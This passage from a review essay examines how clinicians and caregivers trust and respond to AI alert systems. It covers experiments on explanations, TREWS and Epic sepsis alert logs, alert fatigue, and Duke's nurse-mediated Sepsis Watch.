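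In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans (2025) tested explanations and two other design features in a fictional system that predicted a patient's risk of sepsis in the next 48 hours. The 292 participants were 278 German medical students, 8 physicians and 6 nursing professionals. Each saw one of eight versions of the system, which differed in whether they listed the patient data behind the risk score, gave detailed treatment advice as part of the clinical workflow, and required a signature.

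Explaining the score raised trust by about half a point on a five-point scale, and detailed advice raised it by about a quarter of a point. Requiring a signature had no clear effect on trust, but it made participants feel more strongly that the system threatened their professional identity, for example by reducing their control over clinical decisions.

Ackerhans concludes that explanations also increase this sense of threat directly, but reduce it indirectly by raising trust. The evidence for the direct effect is weak. It was significant in the full statistical model but not in a simpler one, and the overall effect of explanations on perceived threat was close to zero.

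The effect on trust is clearer, but it isn't evidence that trust became better calibrated. The system was fictional and had no record of right and wrong predictions, so participants trusted it more without learning anything about its accuracy. They also didn't have to respond to a patient, so the experiment can't show whether explaining an alert would lead to a faster response.

### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

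In another experiment, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated sepsis patients. They examined a mannequin, read charts and prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because the dose of a drug or fluid was far too high or too low. The researchers wrote all the recommendations, but the physicians believed they came from a real AI system.

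The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. When the advice was unsafe, they either stopped it or asked for a senior opinion 92% of the time. Clinicians in the vignette experiment rejected only half of the wrong advice, but the comparison is loose because the physicians here were specialists judging extreme doses.

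Explanations probably contributed little to this result. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at its explanation or spend significantly more time rechecking the patient's charts. The most likely reason for the result is that they already knew what a reasonable dose was. A relative who gets an alert about an "unusual" morning has no comparable standard for judging it.

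In this judge-first experiment, the physicians had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's. They still changed their prescription in 46% of cases, which shows that advice can influence people even after they have made an initial judgement. Because everyone judged first, it is unclear whether the advice would have influenced them more often without this step.

### Do explanations raise trust in wrong advice?

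Some critics, including Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explanations make people trust AI whether or not it is right. Afroogh and colleagues say that explanations of complex models usually come from a simpler approximation, which may misrepresent how the model reached its output. They add that users can't detect this, and that a plausible explanation makes users feel they understand. They cite a study in which uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones, and evidence that explanations make people rely more on language models' answers, both correct and incorrect.

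The main clinical example is a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from a bad model, but not that they made matters worse, because the drop includes the effect of the biased predictions themselves.

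Afroogh and colleagues prefer that experts verify AI outputs against outcomes. They compare this to how doctors have safely used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites other researchers who favour rigorous validation for similar reasons.

Whether explanations help may depend on their content. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations improved decisions about when to rely on AI if they showed where and why the AI might fail. The imaging review also found better diagnostic performance in about two-thirds of studies, which suggests that explanations do more than create blind trust.

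Accuracy can improve even if people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time and an AI system is right 85% of the time. If the physician adopts the system's answer in a random 40% of cases, they will be right 79% of the time. If a persuasive explanation raises that share to 70%, their accuracy rises to 82%. But the physician is no better at spotting errors and now follows 70% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. To show that an explanation improves calibration, researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

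Clinicians' preferences make the critics' concern more serious. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive-care clinicians and nurses in London, who wanted a clear rationale and preferred suggestions that matched their own views. A doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one type of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". If clinicians are most receptive to reasons they already agree with, explanations may persuade them most when they and the AI make the same mistake.

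Higher trust is not evidence that an explanation works, as the critics say, but the research they cite doesn't show that every explanation fails. An explanation can help calibrate trust if it gives caregivers evidence that distinguishes true alerts from false ones. Explanations can also be useful without improving calibration. The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk so that they could decide whether and how to act.

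### Telling people what a model can't do

Ventura and colleagues tested whether disclosing a model's limits improves calibration. They showed 418 UK adults 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Each participant had first received one of five introductions, which contained no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a warning. The warning showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

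For each lesion, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, with the chance to earn a bonus for good estimates. The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on these ratings compared with the introduction that had no examples. It had no clear effect on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the whole system once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. Positive and negative examples did not differ in their effects, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

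The warning may have failed because it was too general. Participants learned that small distortions could mislead the model, but not which of the 15 predictions were wrong. They also did not seem to separate trust from accuracy, since the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. This supports the earlier suspicion that a trust rating may be mostly an estimate of accuracy when little is at stake.

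Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and the AI's actual performance. It explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that participants responded only weakly to the quality of the predictions. The set can explain much of the variation in the gap even if nobody notices how good the predictions are. For example, if everyone rated their trust at 70%, the gap would be 10 points for a set with 60% accuracy and 20 points for one with 90% accuracy, so the set would explain all of the variation in the gap.

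Average trust was close to the average accuracy that participants experienced, but the researchers caution that this may be a coincidence. Participants did not have to follow or reject any prediction, so it is unknown whether the warning would have changed what they did about a suspicious mole.

### A system that warns about misplaced trust

The designs so far give everyone the same information. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates each user's trust and warns them when it seems too high or too low. At every step it calculates

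gap = H − M

where H is the estimate of the person's trust and M the estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. If the gap is larger than a threshold, the system classes the person as overtrusting. If it is below minus the threshold, it classes them as undertrusting. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. These are four of the steps from one session on a legal task:

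| Step | H | M | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Overtrust |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Overtrust |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Overtrust |

The session began in undertrust because M started at the language model's score on a general knowledge test. All 15 sessions started this way, before anyone had used the chatbot. M then changed only when a human observer recorded a flaw or an improvement, many of which the researchers had introduced themselves. The large gap at step 5 arose partly because M fell before the participant had seen the flawed answer.

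The warnings had little effect. When people seemed to overtrust the system, a message told them to verify its output because it could make mistakes. This message alone left H unchanged in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust in which observers tried it, but it did so by raising M, so the result does not show that users had become better at judging the system. Observers also chose when to intervene, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an intervention from that of its timing.

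Ding and colleagues present CRiDiT as a testbed and did not try it with care alerts. Adapting it would first require a different measure of trust. About 85% of the weight in the current measure, H, comes from whether people accept the system's output, and the rest comes from their ratings. A care worker who visits after every alert would therefore appear to trust the sensor highly, even if she expected to find nothing wrong. Researchers would need to ask her what share of alerts she thinks are true, ideally before she finds out whether the latest one was.

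They would also have to replace M with the actual share of alerts that are true, which takes a long time to measure. For the fall sensor with a predictive value of 18%, estimating that share to within 6 percentage points, the smallest CRiDiT threshold, requires about 160 confirmed alerts. One resident would take 18 years to produce that many. A care home with 40 similar residents would have enough after about five and a half months, but the average might not apply to any particular resident. For sepsis, even 160 alerts may not be enough, because staff often can't confirm which ones were true.

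Trust in the absence of an alert needs a separate measure. In the example, a fall occurs on about 1 in 1,950 days without an alert. A daughter who thinks the risk is 1 in 50 overestimates it 39-fold, but the gap between her estimate and the actual risk is only about 0.02, too small to trigger a warning at any of the three thresholds. Measuring the actual risk also requires someone to find the falls that the sensor missed.

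Even an accurately measured gap between a caregiver's trust and the system's reliability may not justify a warning. A care worker who thinks half of the alerts are true, when only 18% are, overtrusts the sensor by 32 percentage points, but she should visit after an alert in either case. The warning would interrupt her without improving her decision. CRiDiT's message for undertrust, that people "can rely on" the system, could do harm because a relative might respond by checking less often on days without alerts. It would be more useful to warn caregivers only when their misjudgement would lead them to the wrong action.

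### What older adults wanted from an alert

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 about explanations they might receive at home. The 11 couples and one individual were recruited through a programme for people with mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers. They viewed storyboards in which a robot called Rosey gave a routine reminder or an emergency alert, then explained why. For a possible kitchen fire, the explanations referred to an earlier conversation about leaving the stove on, a smoke detector and high temperature, food the person had left cooking, or Rosey's 95% confidence.

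For reminders, explanations based on earlier conversations received the largest share of positive ratings, and participants liked a warm tone. In emergencies, they preferred explanations based on sensor readings and wanted Rosey to be brief and direct. One participant said he would be "pretty mad" if Rosey were too sweet when his kitchen might be on fire.

Confidence figures received the smallest share of positive ratings in both situations. Participants asked what a figure such as 92% was based on, and some thought it made Rosey sound overconfident. A few with technical backgrounds were more open to numbers, and one suggested using broad ranges instead. People who doubt such figures might ignore even a well-calibrated probability. But *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study in which medical AI improved diagnostic accuracy more when it gave confidence scores, so the format that suits clinicians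 may not suit families.

Caregivers also wanted explanations to convey how urgent an alert was. One said she would only worry if an alert told her that her husband might have fallen, but would drop everything if it added that there had been a loud thud and then no movement for about five minutes. Such a message could improve calibration as well as trust if this pattern is more common after real falls. Another participant wanted Rosey to tell him that his watch had given false readings before and ask whether he felt all right, which would warn him of a specific limitation when it was relevant. Some caregivers hoped the same explanations could keep adult children informed, much as AI-written summaries for relatives do.

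These were reactions to stories, and what people want in an alert may not help them respond well to it. None of the studies described here on these designs recorded responses to live alerts or measured whether people kept using a system. A search found no trials that measured alert response, but it was too narrow to rule them out. Such a trial could randomly assign care homes to fall alerts with or without sensor details. The main outcome should be how quickly staff reach residents who have really fallen.

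## TREWS sepsis alerts at five hospitals

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed a log of how clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals responded to live sepsis warnings between April 2018 and March 2020. The warnings came from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to detect sepsis. A wrong response could harm a real patient, unlike in the vignette experiment or the simulated ward.

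### How an alert reaches a clinician

TREWS estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes, past procedures, medical history and medication. Its developers left out antibiotics, presumably so that the score would not just reflect a physician's existing suspicion. All five hospitals used the same model, but before each one started using it, the developers set that hospital's alert threshold to catch 80% of the sepsis cases in its past records.

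The alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list, and it doesn't interrupt other work. Clicking it opens a page that shows the measurements behind the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. Stars mark the most important measurements. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the risk score changes.

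A physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. They are not required to respond. Nurses can screen an alert first and pass it on if they see signs of infection or confusion. Some hospitals assign dedicated nurses to sepsis alerts, but TREWS relies on the staff already caring for the patient.

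*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the version at the first hospital also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. The developers added this requirement after clinicians said they wanted to be able to verify alerts at the bedside. It probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it also delayed them.

### The rollout

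Each hospital introduced TREWS in three steps. Educators, including members of the development team, first explained the system to staff and recruited clinicians to champion it, while the alerts ran hidden from staff. A subset of users then tried it, and finally the hospital switched it on in the emergency department and all inpatient units. The first hospital did so in March 2018, and the other four followed between October 2018 and May 2019. Throughout, the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails on how staff were using the alerts.

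The log covers only the period after the final step. Emergency staff at the first hospital had been using TREWS since November 2017, so the log leaves out the months in which they formed their first impressions. The response rates reflect the training and follow-up as well as the software, and a hospital that installed TREWS without the training and follow-up might get fewer responses.

### What clinicians did with 31,591 alerts

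TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital admissions) and flagged 31,591 of them, about 13 per hospital per day. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the flagged encounters within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, with the same figures of 89% and 38%. The interview study cites the published version as the source of the 73% figure.

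Henry and colleagues also used the records to identify afterwards which patients had sepsis. Their counts give this breakdown:

| | Confirmed | Dismissed | Not evaluated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis according to the records | 5,388 | 2,215 | 430 | 8,033 |
| No sepsis according to the records | 5,256 | 15,384 | 2,918 | 23,558 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 3,348 | 31,591 |

By this standard, 25% of the alerts were true. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the true alerts they evaluated and 25% of the false ones, so they were not accepting alerts at random. When they confirmed an alert, the patient had sepsis 51% of the time, compared with 13% when they dismissed it.

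However, the agreement between clinicians and records is partly circular. A patient counts as having sepsis in the records only if someone ordered tests or treatment for a suspected infection around the time of organ dysfunction. A physician who confirms a borderline case will probably place such orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as a true case. If she dismisses the alert and nobody orders anything, the patient counts as a false alert. Clinicians also judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some of the 2,215 dismissals may have been correct when made, with sepsis developing later.

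TREWS did not flag 1,772 patients with sepsis, or about 1 in 247 patients without an alert. Nobody recorded whether clinicians examined patients less carefully because the icon was missing, so the log contains no evidence about reliance in the narrow sense.

### Evaluating an alert is not agreeing with it

The 89% is the share of alerts that clinicians evaluated, not the share they trusted or followed. It includes the alerts they dismissed, which made up 62% of those evaluated. Henry and colleagues distinguish between entering an evaluation, judging the alert correct and treating the patient, and clinicians can do the first often while rarely doing the other two.

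Careful and careless dismissals also look the same in the log. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), a study of 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, one admitted to often dismissing sepsis pop-ups "just to get it off the screen". Clinicians have less reason to do this with TREWS because its icon doesn't block their work. But a careless dismissal would still count as a response, while a physician who saw the icon, examined the patient and ordered antibiotics would not count as having responded unless they opened the page.

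Nurses can acknowledge nearly every alert without doing anything new in response, as another hospital log shows. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports 2,643 alerts on an obstetric unit, where nurses left fewer than 1% unacknowledged. In 52% of cases, the nurse responded that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way, and in another 28%, that she would notify the doctor. The 28% is a better measure than the acknowledgement rate of how often an alert led to something new, although the log records only what nurses said they would do.

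### Who responded and who dismissed true cases

Henry and colleagues examined what predicted a prompt response in 3,775 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. A second analysis covered 2,463 of the patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated promptly, all of whom received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients (29%).

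The table gives adjusted risk ratios. A ratio of 1.22 means the outcome was 22% more likely when the factor was present, after accounting for the other factors.

| Factor | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed despite sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | 1.01 (not significant) |
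| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| More severe acute illness | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.46 |
| Few typical signs of sepsis | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.28 |
| Alert between 3pm and 11pm | 0.98 (not significant) | 1.20 |
| Alert between 11pm and 7am | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.19 |

Because most alerts got a prompt response anyway, a ratio of 1.22 could mean a large drop in late or missing evaluations. If clinicians without recent experience evaluated 70% of alerts in time, those with it would evaluate 85% in time, and the share of late or missing evaluations would halve, from 30% to 15%.

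The effect of alert volume was small, equivalent to a fall from 82% to 77%, for example. The comparison is also a weak test of alert fatigue, because "high" volume meant more alerts than the unit's median and more than two in a day, so three alerts across a whole unit could qualify. High volume made no clear difference to whether clinicians wrongly dismissed an alert once they had opened it.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts for severely ill patients. Distrust is one possible explanation, since clinicians in the survey reported less trust in AI for the critically ill. Another is that a patient with several serious problems may have a fast pulse or failing kidneys from causes other than sepsis, and a physician may reasonably favour one of those.

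The analysis included only patients with sepsis, so it can't show whether emergency clinicians or recent users also confirmed more false alerts. A clinician who confirmed every alert would never dismiss a true one, so the lower dismissal rates in the emergency department don't prove that its clinicians judged alerts better.

### Trust, habit or workflow?

Nobody asked the clinicians in the log how much they trusted TREWS. Henry and colleagues suggest that recent users may have developed learned trust, and that conditions in the emergency department may encourage situational trust. The log is consistent with both ideas, but equally consistent with explanations that don't involve trust.

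Stable habits alone could produce the association with recent use, even if clinicians learned nothing from using the system. For example, if half of the clinicians always promptly evaluated 95% of their alerts and the other half 65%, those who promptly evaluated one alert would do the same for the next 83% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. That is a ratio of 1.20, almost exactly the ratio in the log.

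Workflow could also matter. Emergency clinicians look at the electronic record constantly, so they are more likely to notice an icon. They also work under strict sepsis protocols and see many patients they know little about. A ward physician who trusts TREWS just as much may spend the morning on rounds and not see the icon until four hours after it appears. A clinician whose patients triggered no alerts for a month would count as having no recent experience, whatever she thought of the system.

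Researchers could help separate these explanations by measuring trust before the alerts arrive and linking each clinician's answers to their later responses. If trust still predicted responses among clinicians on the same unit with similar past response rates, habit and workflow would be less likely to explain the result. Randomly giving some clinicians extra practice with the system would test whether experience changes their behaviour.

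### How 20 clinicians came to trust TREWS

Some evidence about trust itself comes from interviews that Henry and colleagues conducted with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done.

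This didn't seem to bother them. They said that knowing the system's reasoning in a particular case would not change their decisions, and they had little time to look into details such as which measurements mattered most. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how its developers had tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers and have the system adjusted. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own.

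These accounts differ from those of the London clinicians who wanted a clear rationale for each suggestion. One reason may be that a physician can check a sepsis alert herself by examining the patient, so she needs the system's reasons less than she would for advice to give a particular drug. The hospital's previous alert had also been poor, and TREWS may have benefited from the comparison. One physician called the earlier alert "irritating" because it kept prompting staff for a test after they had ruled out sepsis.

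The physicians insisted that they made their own diagnoses and that an alert could make them consider sepsis without swaying their decision. The log can't show whether this is true because it doesn't record what they would have concluded without the alert. Some worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and let the tool decide. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the physicians mentioned clinical trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

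That last answer and clinicians' descriptions of watching the system both support the idea of learned trust. But the interviewees had used TREWS for months and agreed to talk about it. The researchers also did not link the interview answers to the logged responses to alerts, so a physician who was enthusiastic in an interview could have been one of the slowest to evaluate alerts.

### Did the alerts speed up treatment?

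After adjustment, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for other sepsis patients. The comparison group included patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed late or never evaluated. The difference was 1.12 hours for patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated promptly, whether they confirmed or dismissed them.

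Clinicians who confirm an alert are diagnosing sepsis, and physicians who diagnose sepsis order antibiotics. Confirmation could therefore be associated with faster treatment even if the alerts had no effect. For example, suppose half of the patients are obviously septic and get antibiotics one hour after the alert, while the other half have subtle signs and get them after three hours. If clinicians promptly confirm the alerts for the obvious cases and dismiss the others, patients with confirmed alerts will get antibiotics two hours sooner than patients with dismissed ones.

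Henry and colleagues adjusted for age, severity, symptoms and other recorded factors, which barely changed the result (the unadjusted difference was 1.90 hours). But the records don't include everything a physician notices at the bedside, and the adjustment couldn't account for what wasn't recorded. An emergency physician described the same limitation in TREWS during the interviews, saying it "can't help you with what it can't see". The antibiotic order may also have come before the confirmation, since the researchers only required it to come after the alert.

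A second TREWS study has the same weakness. It followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, of whom 6,877 had sepsis and an alert before starting antibiotics, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). The study linked prompt confirmation to lower mortality. It did not randomly assign patients to have their alerts confirmed, although Mirugwe (2026) calls it a trial in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In the adoption study, clinicians dismissed more of the true alerts for severely ill patients, who were more likely to die anyway. If that happened here too, patients without confirmation would have had higher mortality even if the alerts were useless, unless the study fully adjusted for how ill they were.

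The review also describes two randomised trials of other sepsis alerts. In the first, with 598 emergency patients at one hospital, a warning in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. This trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist. In the second, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell by only four minutes. Alerts can therefore speed up treatment, though these effects are much smaller than 1.85 hours.

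*Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, an AJMC article by a hospital team, appears to describe the first of these trials and identifies the warning as Epic's, the electronic records company. Epic's sepsis model has a much worse reputation than TREWS, but the evidence that its alerts cause faster treatment may be stronger.

### The comparison with Epic's model

Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians responded to TREWS partly because it was more accurate than competing systems. They note that clinicians confirmed more than one in three evaluated TREWS alerts, whereas only 2.4% of alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model were correct. But the TREWS figure is based on clinicians' opinions, while an Epic alert was counted as correct only if sepsis began within 24 hours.

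A fairer comparison uses patient records and the whole hospital stay for both systems. That gives 25% for TREWS and 12% for the Epic model, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The gap shrinks from about sixteenfold to about twofold. The time window can matter as much as the model, as results from two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* show:

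| System and setting | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true | What counted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82% | 25% | Sepsis at any time in the encounter |
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 33% | 12% | Sepsis during the rest of the stay |
| Epic version 1, two emergency departments | 41% | 31% | Sepsis at any time in the encounter |
| The same alerts | 15% | 8% | Sepsis within a six-hour window |
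| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60% | 13–26% | Sepsis after the alert |

The last row comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters. The threshold score needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites. This variation supports the TREWS developers' decision to set a separate threshold for each hospital.

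TREWS still looks better because it caught more cases with a similar or higher share of true alerts. But Wong and colleagues ignored predictions made after sepsis began, while the 82% for TREWS counts every sepsis patient it flagged, regardless of when. At the first hospital, TREWS also waited for organ dysfunction before alerting, which makes alerts more likely to be true because organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis.

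Response rates are even harder to compare. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times at Yale's hospitals in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. Mirugwe attributes this rate as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model. The TREWS rate was 89%, but it counts each patient encounter once, while the Epic model may have fired repeatedly for the same patient. If each patient triggered eight alerts and staff acknowledged one of the eight, the rate would be 12.5%, even though staff had acknowledged an alert for every patient.

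Both comparisons come from people with a financial interest. AgileMD's page promotes eCART, a rival tool, and reports that nurses at Yale complete the required assessment for more than 90% of its warnings. TREWS is now a product of Bayesian Health, which was founded by Suchi Saria, who led the research. Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to a share of the revenue, and Saria and the university also own equity. These interests are a reason to look closely at the choice of evaluation as the main measure of success and at the comparison with 2.4%, though they don't make the log wrong.

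### Alert volume and lasting response

The TREWS log has too few alerts per clinician to reveal much about alert fatigue. Its 1,965 clinicians entered an average of about 14 evaluations each in up to two years. The interview study reports that use of the system remained high at all five hospitals, but this shows only that clinicians kept responding to occasional alerts.

Clinicians seem to pay less attention to alerts when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used electronic records to test whether outpatient clinicians respond less to drug alerts and care reminders because they are overloaded or because they keep seeing the same alert. According to the summary in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, clinicians paid less attention to each alert when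 there were more alerts per visit.

Alert volume can also rise without a change to the software. EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns* reports that Epic sepsis alerts increased by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic, although hospitals had fewer patients. The figure comes from a study that counted alerts at 24 US hospitals but did not count responses to them.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time to reduce the burden on staff. However, when *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated muting for the second version of Epic's sepsis model in one regional health system, the model's ability to separate patients with and without sepsis fell almost to chance. Patients who developed sepsis often triggered false alerts early on, and the muting that followed also suppressed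 later, useful alerts. Muting could therefore reduce the number of alerts while giving staff good reason to trust them less.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded whether clinicians keep responding to sepsis alerts over time. Recent evidence on alert fatigue comes mostly from clinicians' own reports. In Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 80 trainee physicians at a Pennsylvania hospital gave their views on a rule-based pop-up that appeared whenever they opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Fifty (62.5%) reported fatigue from excessive alerts, and 62 (77.5%) found the alert unhelpful.

 

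Among the 67 trainees who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, the main complaints were alerts for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis (75%) and for patients already receiving treatment (69%). Fifty-nine of the 67 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. Only 14% of the hospital's trainees answered the March 2022 survey, so those with the strongest complaints may be overrepresented. The survey didn't measure how often trainees acted on an alert.

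Timing may explain part of their frustration. The Australian doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, since they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that measured only fatigue could therefore wrongly conclude that such alerts were working well.

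## Sepsis Watch and automatic calls to the rapid response team

A TREWS alert goes only to the clinicians already caring for the patient, so it has no effect if none of them opens it. Two other hospital systems have tried to depend less on any one clinician by involving a rapid response team, which goes to hospital patients whose condition worsens. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses from the team review a sepsis model's alerts and call the physician. In a group of New Jersey hospitals, software alerts the team directly.

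*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* gives the reasoning behind both arrangements. Even hospitals with a rapid response team sometimes fail to rescue patients, mostly because nobody notices the deterioration or calls the team, and both steps depend on individual bedside staff. Industries that need to be very reliable build in redundancy so that one failure doesn't make the whole system fail.

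### A nurse between the model and the physician

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describes how Duke used its system, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates how likely each patient is to meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The response then follows these steps:

1. An app shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means that the patient already meets the criteria, and red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk.
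2. A rapid response nurse monitors the app from another part of the hospital and reads the records of patients with black or red cards.
3. The nurse telephones the senior emergency physician to discuss the patient.
4. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps make sure that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments.
5. The nurse keeps checking the patient's progress and calls again if something is missing.

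The nurse's review can make the alerts that reach physicians more credible. Suppose that the model raises 200 alerts, of which 25% are true, and that the nurse calls about 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones:

| | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the model | 50 | 150 | 200 | 25% |
| Calls to the physician | 45 | 60 | 105 | 43% |

The physician gets about half as many interruptions, and each is much more likely to be justified. But the nurse dismisses five true alerts before they reach the physician, who may also reject some of the other 45. For patients whose sepsis the physician wouldn't otherwise notice, having a nurse screen the alerts is safer only if physicians respond to a nurse's call much more often than to an icon or pop-up.

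Physicians told Sandhu that they were more likely to ignore alerts in the electronic record, whereas a call from a nurse got their attention at once and caused less fatigue. They still disliked the interruptions, and one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The nurses responded by grouping several patients into one call, avoiding shift changes, and mentioning something from the patient's record to show that they had read it.

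The calls also caused delays. The model could identify high-risk patients within an hour of arrival, but nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call. One nurse described waiting an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with an emergency.

### Why nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than physicians did

Sandhu interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019, starting four months after Sepsis Watch went live. Both groups said they didn't know enough about machine learning to assess the model, so they judged it by its apparent accuracy and usefulness. The nurses thought it was accurate and much better than the warning score they had used before, but the physicians trusted it less.

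The two groups had seen different evidence. One nurse was impressed that patients flagged by Sepsis Watch had later arrived in the nurse's intensive-care unit. Patients who turned out to be only mildly ill would not have gone there, so the nurse would have seen more of the system's successes than its false alarms. One physician remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and several false alarms about patients with conditions such as chronic lung disease. Neither clinician had seen a representative sample of alerts, so their impressions were not good estimates of the system's accuracy.

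The nurses also received figures on the programme's success, while several physicians were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven physicians, which may have made the nurses more favourable towards it.

An alert can also be accurate without being useful. One physician complained that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood. The physician inferred that the model weighted these orders heavily. If so, the call partly repeated a suspicion the physician already had. The physicians thought Sepsis Watch would be more useful to trainees, or in hospitals with less experience treating sepsis.

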